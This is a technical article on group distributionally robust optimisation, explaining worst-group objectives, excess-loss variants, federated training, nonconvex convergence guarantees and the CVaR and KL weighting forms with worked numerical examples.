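# Group distributionally robust optimisation: training for the worst-performing groups with CVaR and KL weights

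## Why train for the worst-off group, and what the guarantees measure

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, trains machine-learning models on data that fall into known groups, such as patients from different hospitals or photographs of different kinds of people. It minimises the model's error on whichever group has the highest error, whereas standard training minimises the average error over all examples. It is a special case of distributionally robust optimisation, in which the designer chooses a set of data distributions that the model might be used on and trains it for the worst of them. In group DRO, this set consists of every possible mixture of the groups.

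A model can have high average accuracy and still do badly on one group. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a standard image network to tell blond from dark hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, which they split into four groups by hair colour and gender. On new photographs, the network was right 94.8% of the time overall but only 41.1% of the time on its worst group, which is worse than random guessing. The smallest group, blond men, made up 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs, so a model could misclassify all of them and lose less than one percentage point of average training accuracy.

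### The objective

Suppose there are N groups, and let w be the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Let ℓ_i(w) be the expected loss of group i, meaning the mean penalty for the model's errors over that group's whole distribution. Average-loss training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the mean loss over all training examples. If group i supplies a share q_i of the examples, this amounts to minimising Σ_i q_i ℓ_i(w), apart from sampling error, so a group with 1% of the data has a weight of 1%.

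Group DRO lets the weights vary. Let Δ be the set of weight vectors p = (p_1, …, p_N) that have no negative entries and sum to one. The objective is

min_w max_{p ∈ Δ} Σ_i p_i ℓ_i(w).

For a fixed model, the inner maximum is the model's loss on the mixture of groups where it performs worst. The outer minimisation selects the model for which this loss is smallest.

The inner maximum always falls on a single group. Once w is fixed, the losses are just N numbers, and no weighted average of N numbers can exceed the largest of them. The average reaches the largest when the whole weight sits there. With losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, equal weights give about 0.47; every bit of weight that moves from the first two groups to the third raises the sum, until the third group holds it all and the sum is 0.9. (In the language of linear programming, which Sagawa and colleagues use, the optimum lies at a vertex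 of Δ.) If two groups tie for the largest loss, any split of the weight between them gives the same value. The objective therefore reduces to

min_w max_i ℓ_i(w),

and a model whose worst group has a loss of 0.3 has a loss of at most 0.3 on every mixture. Which group is worst can change whenever w changes, and the weights jump with it. Two softened versions, the CVaR and KL forms, spread the weight over several groups.

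A model with one parameter, w, illustrates how group DRO differs from average-loss training. Suppose the two group losses are w² and (w − 1)², so that the first group does best at w = 0 and the second at w = 1, and the first group supplies 90% of the data. Average-loss training gives w = 0.1, with losses of 0.01 and 0.81. Group DRO gives w = 0.5, where both losses are 0.25. This lowers the worst group's loss from 0.81 to 0.25 but raises the average over the data from 0.09 to 0.25. Such ties are common because, as long as one group alone has the highest loss and that loss can still fall, a small change in w lowers the maximum. Progress therefore tends to stop where a second group's loss is equally high.

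Słowik and Bottou (2021) give an example with a linear classifier and two groups in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*. Average-loss training classified 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority correctly, while group DRO classified 83% and 82% correctly. They report that average accuracy rose from 77.5% to 82.5%, but this average weights the two groups equally. If the majority made up 80% of the people, the share of people classified correctly would fall from about 89% to about 83%.

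### Why anyone would pay this price

One reason to train for the worst-off group is that the developer may not know who will use the model. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, imagine a developer whose training data come mostly from expensive phones, 70% of whose owners are software engineers or other technical users. Most of the phones on which the model will run belong to a population that is 5% technical. The developer has no special reason to weight the groups by their shares in the training data, which depend even on which phones happened to be charging or online when the data were gathered. Medical records have the same weakness. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026) notes that the mix of patients reflects which tests doctors were ordering at the time, and that clinical practice changes.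 If the designer knows nothing about the future mix of groups, the largest group loss is the lowest upper bound on the model's loss that is sure to hold for every possible mix.

Mohri and colleagues prove that more data from the wrong mix of groups does not help, using an example with a single input and two possible labels. In the first group the label is always 1, and in the second it follows a fair coin. The model states a probability for label 1, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true label. Training on an equal mix with unlimited data gives a probability of 3/4, with a loss of 0.29 in the first group and 0.84 in the second. Group DRO gives a probability of 1/2 and a loss of 0.69 in both groups, which lowers the worst-case loss by log(2/√3), or about 0.14.

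The other reason is that a rare group may matter for its own sake, even if the mix of groups never changes. A diagnostic model that fails the patients of one small hospital is a bad model for that hospital, whatever its average performance. Poor performance on a group can also lead to worse performance later. Słowik and Bottou give the example of voice assistants that struggle with some accents. Speakers with those accents stop using the product, their share of the new data shrinks, and the next model serves them worse.

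These reasons support slightly different objectives. Uncertainty about the mix justifies guarding against a population made up entirely of one group only if such a population is plausible, so Mohri and colleagues allow the maximum to be taken over a smaller set of mixtures when the designer knows more. Concern for a rare group doesn't depend on assumptions about future populations, but it does require losses to be comparable across groups, and often they are not.

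### Noisy groups and excess loss

A group can have a high loss because the model fits it worse than it could, or because its labels are inherently unpredictable. The labels of the coin-toss group above are unpredictable, so no model can bring its loss below 0.69. Group DRO still chooses 1/2, the same answer it would give for the coin-toss group alone, and this raises the loss of the perfectly predictable group from 0.29 to 0.69. This is the main objection to the worst-case objective, although the example was meant to support it.

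Agarwal and Zhang (2022) make this objection in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*. In their example, the task is to estimate a mean under squared loss. Every observation in group 1 is 0.1. Each observation in group 2 is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the mean is 0.5 and even the best estimate has a loss of 0.25. The candidate estimates are 0.3 and 0.6.

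| Estimate | Loss, group 1 | Loss, group 2 | Largest loss | Largest excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Group DRO selects 0.6, because 0.26 is less than 0.29. This choice lowers the noisy group's loss by 0.03 and raises the predictable group's by 0.21. If the estimate may be any number between 0 and 1, group DRO selects 0.5, the noisy group's own optimum. The noisy group's loss there is 0.25 and the predictable group's is 0.16, so all the weight stays on the noisy group and the predictable group has no influence on the result. Słowik and Bottou describe a practical example, a group whose photographs came from bad cameras. Its loss exceeds the others' under any model, so plain group DRO amounts to training for that group only, and small gains there come with a massive loss of performance elsewhere.

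The reply is to subtract from each group's loss the part that no model can remove. Let b_i be the lowest loss that the chosen family of models can reach on group i alone. The excess loss, or regret, of group i is ℓ_i(w) − b_i, and the new objective is

min_w max_i [ℓ_i(w) − b_i].

In the last column of the table, the estimate 0.3 is now the best. It is still the best when any value between 0 and 1 is allowed, and it leaves each group's loss 0.04 above that group's best. In the coin-toss example of Mohri and colleagues, the answer moves from 1/2 to 4/5. The same subtraction would change nothing in average-loss training, because it only shifts the whole objective by a constant. It matters here because it can change which group has the largest value.

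The values b_i are not known in advance. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, analyse what estimating them requires when the losses are convex. Their simplest method first trains a separate model on each group, taking T steps per group. It then estimates the loss of each model on fresh examples, and trains the shared model with those estimates in place of the b_i. Each of the three stages uses N × T examples, 3NT in all, and the error shrinks at the same rate as for plain group DRO, in proportion to √(log N / T). The method therefore needs only a constant factor more examples than plain group DRO. It also requires training N extra models, which takes little computation for four hospitals and a linear classifier but a great deal for large neural networks.

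A harder problem is that b_i is estimated least accurately for small groups. Konti and colleagues estimated the attainable losses by nested cross-validation, which chooses a model on one part of a group's data and scores it on another, and then lowered each estimate by a margin for its uncertainty. On synthetic data with known attainable losses, where the rarest group had 100 examples, training on excess loss reduced the worst group's excess loss from 0.270 to 0.124. On records from four cardiology hospitals, it gave a worse result than plain group DRO, 0.276 against 0.197. The Swiss hospital had 123 patients, and the margin had lowered its estimate from 0.238 to 0.076. The hospital comparison is also unreliable, because the excess loss is calculated from these uncertain estimates. By raw loss on the worst hospital, the excess-loss model was slightly better, at 0.558 against 0.589.

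Even if b_i were known exactly, the excess-loss objective could still select a questionable model. Agarwal and Zhang give an example with three candidate models, one of which both objectives reject. Of the other two, model A has losses of 0.5 on the first group and 0.9 on the second, while model B has losses of just over 0.5 on the first group and 0.4 on the second. The excess-loss objective selects A for its slightly lower loss on the first group, because that group's loss could in principle reach zero. Plain group DRO selects B, which they call arguably the right choice.

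Subtracting b_i can also hide poor performance. A group with bad cameras has a large b_i, so its excess loss can be small even when its actual loss is high. Słowik and Bottou advise designers to check first whether each b_i is acceptable. If one is not, no choice of weights will help, because no shared model from the same family can beat b_i on that group. The remedy is better data or a different model family. Checking b_i first seems right. Excess loss is a sensible target when nobody can reduce the remaining noise and each group is large enough to measure it.

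### Learning from samples, and from data that stay where they are

The gradient of a loss is the vector of its slopes with respect to each number in w, and a small step against the gradient lowers the loss. Computing the gradient exactly requires a pass over all the data, so stochastic gradient descent estimates it from a small random batch of examples, takes a step, and repeats. The standard theory requires the estimate to be unbiased, meaning correct on average over the random choice of batch. For fixed weights p, an unbiased estimate is easy to get by sampling from every group and weighting the results by p_i.

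The largest group loss in a batch overstates the largest true group loss on average. If two groups have the same true loss, for example, one of them will nearly always look worse in any particular batch. An algorithm that updates on the worst group in each batch is therefore partly responding to sampling noise.

Training is harder when the groups' data are on different machines. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term federated learning for training a shared model on data that remain with their owners, such as the text people type on their phones. Each owner's machine is a client, and a central server coordinates the clients. In each round, the server sends the current model to a random selection of clients. Each selected client takes several gradient steps on its own data, called local steps, and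 sends back the changed model. The server then averages these models, giving more weight to clients with more examples. The raw data stay on the clients, but the updates can still reveal something about them. For a simple model that counts words, the non-zero entries of a gradient show which words the user typed.

Communication limits training in this arrangement far more than computation on the phones does. McMahan and colleagues assumed upload speeds of 1 megabyte per second or less, and phones that join only while charging and on an unmetered connection, so that each takes part in a few rounds a day. By doing more local work between exchanges, they cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with averaging after every gradient step. The average of two neural networks may perform poorly, however. When they averaged two digit recognisers that had started from different random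 values, the result was bad, but when the two had started from the same values, the average was better than either network alone. Federated averaging restarts all clients from the same model in every round.

Group DRO can be applied to federated learning by treating each client as a group. When there are very many clients, Mohri and colleagues prefer to treat each cluster of similar clients as a group instead. But the server's average uses the weights for average-loss training. The weights for worst-client training depend on how a client's loss compares with the other clients' losses, which no client has access to between rounds.

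### What a guarantee means without convexity

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never goes below the graph. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum. The losses of linear and logistic regression are convex in w, and the maximum of several convex functions is also convex.

In that setting, theorems about group DRO bear on the quantity that matters, because they guarantee that the trained model's worst-group loss is within ε of the lowest that any model in the family can reach. *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) achieves this with on the order of N log N / ε² examples, close to the N/ε² that every algorithm needs in the worst case. Halving ε takes about four times the data. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization over Decentralized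 Networks* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends such guarantees to networks of workers, with or without a central server. The error shrinks as √(log N / T) over T rounds, and the bound applies to the models that individual workers hold, whereas earlier results covered only a global average that no worker holds.

Neural network losses are not convex in w, so theorems about them usually give a weaker guarantee, that the algorithm finds an ε-stationary point. A point w is ε-stationary if the gradient of the objective F(w) has norm at most ε, which means that a small step in any direction changes F by at most about ε per unit of distance. *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* (Arjevani, Foster and colleagues, 2019) determines how many stochastic gradients it takes to find such a point when F is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at a bounded rate. In the worst case,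 any algorithm that relies on unbiased stochastic gradients needs on the order of ε⁻⁴ of them, and plain stochastic gradient descent achieves that order. If the noisy gradients also vary smoothly with w, in the mean-square sense, the number drops to the order of ε⁻³. Halving ε multiplies the number of gradients by 16 in the first case and by 8 in the second.

The kinks in group DRO's objective create a further difficulty. The standard illustration, used by Hu, Zhu and Yang (2023) in *Non-Smooth Weakly-Convex Finite-sum Coupled Compositional Optimization*, is the function |x|, whose slope is −1 to the left of zero and +1 to the right. For any ε below 1, the only ε-stationary point is the exact minimum. Even a billionth away from zero, the slope still has size 1, the same as at a distance of a thousand. *Complexity of finding near-stationary points of convex functions stochastically* (2018)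 states that, for functions with kinks, algorithms that work from gradients cannot in general find points with small slopes.

Worst-group objectives have such kinks wherever two groups tie for worst, as *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) observes for the excess-loss version. The earlier example with losses w² and (w − 1)² has one at its solution, w = 0.5. There the slope of the maximum jumps from −1 to +1 as the worst group changes from the second to the first, and everywhere else the slope is at least 1 in size. Since training tends to end in ties, the solution is usually at a kink.

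The solution starts with weak convexity. A function F is weakly convex if F(w) + (ρ/2)‖w‖² is convex for some constant ρ, so a steep enough quadratic term cancels all its downward curvature. Smooth functions are weakly convex because their slopes change at a bounded rate. The maximum of several smooth group losses is also weakly convex, because adding the quadratic term to the maximum is the same as adding it to every group's loss and then taking the maximum, and a maximum of convex functions is convex. *Alternating proximal-gradient steps for (stochastic) nonconvex-concave minimax problems* (2020) proves weak convexity for a broader class of such maxima. Weakly convex functions can have kinks like the bottom of a V, but not like the top of an upside-down V.

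At a kink, a range of slopes takes the place of the gradient. These are the subgradients; for |x| at zero they are all the numbers from −1 to 1, and since zero is among them the point counts as stationary. The remaining task is to measure how close an algorithm has come, and for this Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2018), in *Stochastic model-based minimization of weakly convex functions*, use the Moreau envelope, a smoothed copy of F:

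F_μ(w) = min_v { F(v) + ‖v − w‖² / (2μ) }.

The envelope at w is the minimum over v of F(v) plus a penalty that grows with the distance from v to w. Let ŵ be the point v that attains this minimum. If μ is smaller than 1/ρ, the envelope is differentiable and its gradient at w is (w − ŵ)/μ. When this gradient has norm at most ε, ŵ lies within με of w, F is no higher at ŵ than at w, and some subgradient of F at ŵ has norm at most ε.

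In the earlier example of |x|, setting μ = 1 gives an envelope of x²/2 between −1 and 1 and |x| − 1/2 outside. At x = 0.01 the slope of |x| is 1, but the slope of the envelope is 0.01, and ŵ is exactly zero. The envelope's slope therefore shows that the algorithm is close to the minimum.

A point w is nearly ε-stationary if some other point within distance ε of it has a subgradient of norm at most ε. Guo and Yang (2024), in *Communication-Efficient Federated Group Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use this definition for worst-client training when the objective has kinks. A small envelope gradient implies near-stationarity, up to a constant factor that depends on μ. The algorithm doesn't need to compute the envelope or ŵ, since both can be used only in the proof. Davis and Drusvyatskiy showed that, for weakly convex functions, the ordinary stochastic subgradient method reduces the norm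 of the envelope's gradient to ε within order ε⁻⁴ steps, provided that its subgradient estimates are unbiased.

None of these measures indicates how high the worst-group loss is. Consider a worst group that consists of a single example with true label 1, a model that predicts 1/(1 + e^(−w)), and squared loss. At w = −10 the prediction is almost 0 and the loss is 0.9999, nearly the maximum of 1. The slope there is about 0.00009, so the point is ε-stationary for ε = 0.0001, even though the loss is practically zero at w = 10. An ε-stationary point can be a good minimum, a poor local minimum, a saddle point or a plateau like this one.

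Słowik and Bottou prove that every local minimum of the group DRO objective is a stationary point of the average loss for some mixture of the groups, but with nonconvex losses it need not be a minimum of that average and can even be a local maximum. This happens with the losses tanh(1 + w) + cw² and tanh(1 − w) + cw², when c is small. At w = 0 they are equal, and a move in either direction raises one of them, so the larger of the two losses has a local minimum there. The equal-weight average has a local maximum at the same point. Many algorithms adjust the weights and then take a descent step on the weighted average, which would move them away from the solution. Słowik and Bottou expect such cases to be rare in large networks, where the measured negative curvature along training paths is very weak.

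Stronger guarantees exist for special models. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao and Li, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for learning a single neuron whose worst-case squared loss is within a constant factor of the best possible, even though the problem is nonconvex and the labels may contain arbitrary errors.

### Counting examples and counting rounds

On one machine, the natural measure of efficiency is sample complexity, the number of examples the algorithm processes to reach accuracy ε. Federated learning adds a second measure, communication complexity, which is the number of rounds needed. If training runs for R rounds with I local steps in each, and every step uses one example, each client processes R × I examples but communicates only R times.

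Reducing the number of communication rounds can increase the number of examples each client needs. For the CVaR form, Guo and Yang compare a method that communicates after every step with one that takes many local steps between rounds. The first needs on the order of ε⁻⁶ rounds and as many examples per client, while the second needs ε⁻⁴ rounds but ε⁻⁸ examples. At ε = 0.1, leaving constants aside, that is a million rounds and a million examples for the first method, against ten thousand rounds and a hundred million examples for the second. The second may be better for phones that can join only a few rounds a day but have ample spare computing capacity, as long as they have the data, but it would make little sense in a single data centre.

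Exponents are comparable only when ε measures the same thing. For a convex problem, a bound of order ε⁻² guarantees a worst-group loss within ε of the best. For a smooth nonconvex objective, a bound of order ε⁻³ guarantees a small gradient, and for an objective with kinks, a bound of order ε⁻⁴ guarantees a point near another point with a small subgradient. A smaller exponent does not by itself identify the better method, and the constants this notation omits can outweigh a difference in exponents at the accuracies people use in practice.

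## How CVaR and KL set the weights on groups

The two softened forms of group DRO limit how unequal the group weights can become. CVaR, short for conditional value-at-risk, caps each weight, while the KL form charges for inequality. Guo and Yang write both as cases of one problem:

min_w max_{p ∈ Δ} { Σ_i p_i ℓ_i(w) − λφ(p) }.

The function φ measures how far the weights are from equal, and the positive number λ sets how strongly the objective penalises that distance. If φ is zero everywhere, the objective reduces to plain group DRO. If the group losses are convex in w, the whole objective is also convex in w for any choice of φ, because it is a maximum of convex functions.

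*Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Rockafellar, 2007) describes a large family of risk measures in the same way, as worst cases over alternative probability distributions, which here are mixtures of groups. CVaR's cap on group weights allows some mixtures and excludes the rest, while the KL penalty allows every mixture but subtracts more from its average loss the further it is from equal weights.

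### The CVaR form

In the CVaR form, φ(p) is zero if no weight exceeds 1/K and infinite otherwise. This means λ has no effect, and the designer chooses K, a number between 1 and N.

For a fixed model, the weighted loss is largest when the K groups with the highest losses each get weight 1/K, which uses up all the weight. Any other permitted choice would move weight from a group with a higher loss to one with a lower loss, so the maximum is the mean of the K largest group losses.

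Computing this mean directly means ranking the groups. An equivalent formula does without the ranking by adding one number s, the threshold:

min_s { s + (1/K) Σ_i (ℓ_i(w) − s)_+ },

where (x)_+ is x if x is positive and zero otherwise. To see that the two agree, take any s and any permitted weights. Since the weights sum to one,

Σ_i p_i ℓ_i = s + Σ_i p_i (ℓ_i − s) ≤ s + (1/K) Σ_i (ℓ_i − s)_+.

The inequality holds because removing the negative terms can only raise the sum, and no weight exceeds 1/K. Every value of s therefore gives an upper bound on the mean of the K largest losses. If s equals the K-th largest loss, only groups with larger losses contribute, s cancels out, and the bound is exact.

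The slope in s is one minus the number of groups with losses above s divided by K, so raising s lowers the value when more than K groups are above it, and lowering s does so when fewer than K are. Any s between the (K+1)-th and the K-th largest loss therefore gives the minimum. Only groups with losses above s affect the model. An algorithm can adjust w and s together without handling N weights and their constraints.

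Guo and Yang multiply this objective by K/N, which leaves the solution unchanged but shrinks the gradients with respect to w by the same factor. This matters when comparing guarantees. With 100 clients and K = 1, a subgradient of norm ε in their scaling corresponds to one of norm 100ε for the worst client's loss.

K need not be a whole number. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) gives the general formula, in which the last group gets whatever weight remains. For example, with K = 2.5, the three groups with the highest losses get weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

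### Where CVaR came from

The threshold formula comes from *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999), a finance paper about choosing investment portfolios with a low risk of large losses. The popular measure of that risk at the time was value-at-risk, the amount that the loss stays below with a given probability, usually 90%, 95% or 99%. Value-at-risk ignores how large the losses beyond that amount are. The value-at-risk of two combined portfolios can also exceed the sum of their separate values-at-risk, and it can have many local minima as a function of the portfolio. CVaR is the mean loss in the worst 10%, 5% or 1% of cases, and it has none of these defects when the loss is a convex function of the portfolio.

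CVaR is defined in terms of value-at-risk, so it looked at least as hard to minimise as value-at-risk. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed that minimising the threshold formula over s gives CVaR directly, with value-at-risk as a by-product. They also proved that minimising jointly over the portfolio and s gives the same answer as minimising CVaR over the portfolio, and that the joint problem is convex if the loss is. Replacing the portfolio with a model, and the possible market outcomes with N equally likely groups, gives the group version. The original proof assumed that the loss distribution has no jumps, but the distribution of N separate group losses does. The sequel, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002), extended the theory to discrete distributions.

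Papers state the level of CVaR in two ways. The worst 5% is level 0.95 for Rockafellar and Uryasev but level 0.05 for Levy and colleagues. Rockafellar's 2007 tutorial mixes the two conventions. It gives the cap on relative weights as 1/α, but its own definition of CVaR requires 1/(1 − α). In the terms used here, the share of groups in the tail is K/N.

### The KL form

The KL form uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the group weights from equal weights,

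φ(p) = Σ_i p_i log(N p_i).

This is zero when all weights are 1/N, and it reaches its maximum of log N when one group has all the weight. The solution has a closed form. Define

F = λ log( (1/N) Σ_i exp(ℓ_i/λ) ) and p*_i = exp(ℓ_i/λ) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j/λ).

Taking the logarithm of p*_i and rearranging gives ℓ_i = F + λ log(N p*_i). Substituting this into the objective gives, for any weights p,

Σ_i p_i ℓ_i − λ Σ_i p_i log(N p_i) = F − λ Σ_i p_i log(p_i/p*_i).

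The last sum is the divergence of p from p*, which is never negative and is zero only when p = p*. The maximum is therefore F, and the weights p* attain it. In *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp*, Gladin, Kroshnin and colleagues (2025) trace this identity, the Gibbs variational principle, to a 1902 work on statistical mechanics.

The ratio of group i's weight to group j's is exp((ℓ_i − ℓ_j)/λ), so a group whose loss is higher by λ has about 2.7 times the weight. No group's weight is zero.

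### From the worst group to the mean

Both forms range between the largest group loss and the mean group loss. With K = 1, the cap excludes nothing, and CVaR is plain group DRO. With K = N, the weights must all be equal. In the KL form, the weights become equal as λ goes to infinity and concentrate on the worst group, or on the groups tied for worst, as λ goes to zero.

At their mildest settings, CVaR and KL both weight every group equally, whatever its size. This matches average-loss training only if the groups have equal shares of the data. A designer who wants the mildest KL setting to give average-loss training can measure the divergence from the data shares instead of from equal weights.

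The KL value is never far from the maximum when λ is small. The sum of the exponentials is at least its largest term and at most N times that term. Dividing by N, taking logarithms and multiplying by λ gives

max_i ℓ_i − λ log N ≤ F ≤ max_i ℓ_i.

F has a similar link to CVaR. Giving weight 1/K to each of the K worst groups has a divergence of log(N/K). Because F is a maximum over all weights, including these, it is at least the mean of the K largest losses minus λ log(N/K), for every K.

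### An example with four groups

Suppose a model has losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.5 on four groups. CVaR with K = 2 gives weights of 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and its value is (0.9 + 1.5)/2 = 1.2. The threshold formula gives the same value for every s from 0.4 to 0.9. At s = 0.65 it gives 0.65 + (0.25 + 0.85)/2 = 1.2, but at s = 0.2 it gives 1.3.

For the KL form with λ = 0.5, the four exponentials are about 1.49, 2.23, 6.05 and 20.09. Their mean is 7.46, and its logarithm is 2.01. Multiplying by λ gives a value of about 1.005. The weights are about 0.05, 0.07, 0.20 and 0.67.

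The KL value is lower than the CVaR value even though KL puts more weight on the worst group. The weighted mean loss under KL is 1.231, and subtracting the penalty of 0.226 for unequal weights gives 1.005. Because of this penalty, the KL value is not an average loss that anyone will experience, so it makes little sense to compare it with a CVaR value to decide which model is more robust.

The two forms also differ when the losses change scale. If training reduces all four losses to a tenth of their size, the CVaR weights stay the same because they depend only on the ranking of the losses. The KL weights become 0.22, 0.23, 0.26 and 0.29, which are close to equal. Rockafellar notes that multiplying all losses by a constant multiplies CVaR by the same constant, but that the KL form lacks this property. A fixed λ therefore reweights the groups less as training narrows the gaps between their losses.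 This may be welcome, but a λ tuned for one loss function will not suit another with a different scale.

### A fixed price or a fixed radius

A designer can also limit the divergence directly, and allow only weights whose divergence from equal is at most r. This set is a KL ball of radius r. By Lagrangian duality, which turns a constraint into a price, the worst weighted loss over the ball is

min_{λ ≥ 0} { λr + λ log( (1/N) Σ_i exp(ℓ_i/λ) ) }.

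Levy and colleagues generalise this formula to a class of divergences. For the four losses above, the weights at λ = 0.5 have a divergence of 0.453, so the ball of radius 0.453 gives the same weights. The largest possible divergence with four groups is log 4, about 1.386.

The penalty λ that corresponds to a given radius depends on the losses, so it changes during training. With a fixed penalty, the weights move further from equal when the gaps between the groups' losses are larger. With a fixed radius, the weights stay within the same distance of equal, and λ becomes one more variable to optimise. If λ falls too close to zero, the objective becomes hard to minimise. *Large-Scale Non-convex Stochastic Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) therefore keeps λ above some λ₀. For a smoothed version of CVaR, the bound on how fast the gradient changes with the model grows as 1/λ₀.

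### A group with an extreme loss

Guo and Yang state that CVaR can be sensitive to outliers and to attacks by malicious clients, and that KL, as the softer penalty, can help where robustness to them is needed. To check this in the four-group example, suppose the last group's loss rises from 1.5 to 5 because its labels are corrupt or a client reports a false value. CVaR with K = 2 still gives that group a weight of 0.5. KL with λ = 0.5 gives it more than 0.999, leaving the other three groups with almost no influence on the model.

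The cap limits the influence of any one group however high its loss, and the charge doesn't, because the gain from moving weight to the worst group grows with its loss while the total charge can't exceed λ log N. For small λ, then, the statement is the wrong way round. It holds when λ is large enough. Suppose one group has loss M and every other group has a loss of at least m. For K between 1 and N, the KL weight on the first group is at most CVaR's 1/K whenever

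λ ≥ (M − m) / log( (N − 1)/(K − 1) ).

If all the other losses equal m, a smaller λ fails to limit the outlier's weight enough. In the example, the threshold is about λ = 4.1. With that λ, the original losses would give weights of 0.22, 0.23, 0.26 and 0.30, so a λ large enough to limit the outlier's weight almost removes the emphasis on high-loss groups in ordinary conditions.

A malicious client can also choose M. If the loss function is unbounded, like negative log probability, a client can report a loss high enough to get nearly all the weight at any fixed λ. If losses lie between 0 and 1, a λ of about 0.42 is enough to limit each client to about 10% of the weight with 100 clients and K = 10.

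Two points support Guo and Yang's view. With K = 1, CVaR gives the worst group all the weight, while KL always gives it less. KL is also steadier when changes are small. If the second group raises its reported loss from 0.4 to 0.91, just above the third group's, CVaR moves 0.5 of the weight from the third group to the second. Under KL with λ = 0.5, the second group's weight rises from 0.07 to 0.18. A KL weight changes by at most 1/(4λ) per unit of that group's loss. KL is therefore more robust to small exaggerations, but CVaR is more robust to enormous ones unless λ is large.

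Other ways of using the divergence do limit extreme losses. With the KL ball of radius 0.453, raising the last loss to 5 lifts that group's weight only from 0.67 to 0.70, and no loss, however high, could lift it much further. Gladin and colleagues modify the divergence itself so that it imposes a hard cap, and call the result Safe KL. For groups with a cap of 1/K, their weights are

p_i = (1/K) / (1 + exp(−(ℓ_i − s)/λ)),

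with s chosen so that the weights sum to one. Under CVaR a group's weight switches from 0 to 1/K at the threshold, and here it follows an S-shaped curve between the same limits.

| Form | Weight on the last group, loss 1.5 | Weight on the last group, loss 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR, K = 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| KL, λ = 0.5 | 0.67 | over 0.999 |
| KL, λ = 4.1 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| KL ball, radius 0.453 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
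| Safe KL, K = 2, λ = 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

Safe KL connects the two forms. For a fixed cap, it approaches CVaR as λ goes to zero, apart from a constant that vanishes with λ. As the cap loosens, it approaches the ordinary KL form. Levy and colleagues combine the two differently, by adding the ordinary KL penalty to the CVaR cap. None of these methods distinguishes a corrupt group from one that the model serves badly, and half the weight is still a lot to give a malicious client. A cap gives meaningful protection only if K is much larger than the number of malicious clients.

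### Why KL is smooth and CVaR has kinks

The KL weights change continuously with the losses, so the gradient of the KL form has no jumps. How fast it can change follows from its second derivative. The gradient is the weighted mean of the group gradients, Σ_i p*_i ∇ℓ_i. When w moves, each group's gradient changes, and so do the weights. The curvature of F in the direction of a unit vector u is therefore the sum of two parts:

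Σ_i p*_i (curvature of ℓ_i along u) + (1/λ) × (variance of the slopes of the ℓ_i along u),

where the variance also uses the weights p*. Suppose each group loss is L-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, and C-Lipschitz, meaning that its slope is never larger than C. The size of the first part is then at most L. The slopes in the second lie between −C and C, so their variance is at most C². The gradient of the KL form thus changes by at most

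L + C²/λ

per unit of distance. The second part is largest when two groups have equal weight and pull the model in opposite directions.

The earlier pair of losses, w² and (w − 1)², shows this at w = 0.5, where the slope of the plain group DRO objective jumps from −1 to 1. Under KL, the slope passes smoothly through zero. The curvature there is 2 + 1/λ, so the objective curves more sharply as λ gets smaller. The curvature is 4 at λ = 0.5 and 102 at λ = 0.01.

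The CVaR objective still has kinks. They occur where the K-th and (K+1)-th largest losses tie, because a tiny change in w can then swap one group for the other in the top K. If the two groups have different gradients, the gradient of the objective jumps by their difference divided by K, which is at most 2C/K in norm. A larger K makes the jumps smaller. Ties higher in the ranking cause no kinks, since both groups have weight 1/K on either side of the tie. In the threshold formula, the same kinks come from the corner of (ℓ_i − s)_+ at ℓ_i = s. Like the plain maximum, the objective is weakly convex when the group losses are smooth, so the guarantees based on the Moreau envelope apply.

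Smoothness allows larger steps and better convergence rates, which seems to favour KL. But if the aim is to minimise the worst group's loss, λ can't stay fixed. The gap between the KL value and the maximum can be as large as λ log N, so guaranteeing a gap of at most ε requires λ = ε/log N. The smoothness bound then becomes

L + C² log N / ε,

which grows as 1/ε. For four groups and ε = 0.01, λ is about 0.0072 and the second term about 139C². A convergence rate for the KL form at fixed λ is a rate for a different objective, and to obtain a rate for the worst group one has to put the growing constant back in.

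Small values of λ also cause numerical trouble. With λ = 0.0072 and a loss of 1.5, the exponential is about e²⁰⁸, far beyond the range of the 32-bit numbers common in machine learning. If the largest loss is known, subtracting it from every loss first prevents the overflow without changing the weights. A proof that uses the exponentials directly can have equally extreme constants, because the slope of exp(ℓ_i/λ) may be exponentially large in 1/λ. Gladin and colleagues give this as one reason for replacing the exponential with a function whose slope has a fixed limit.

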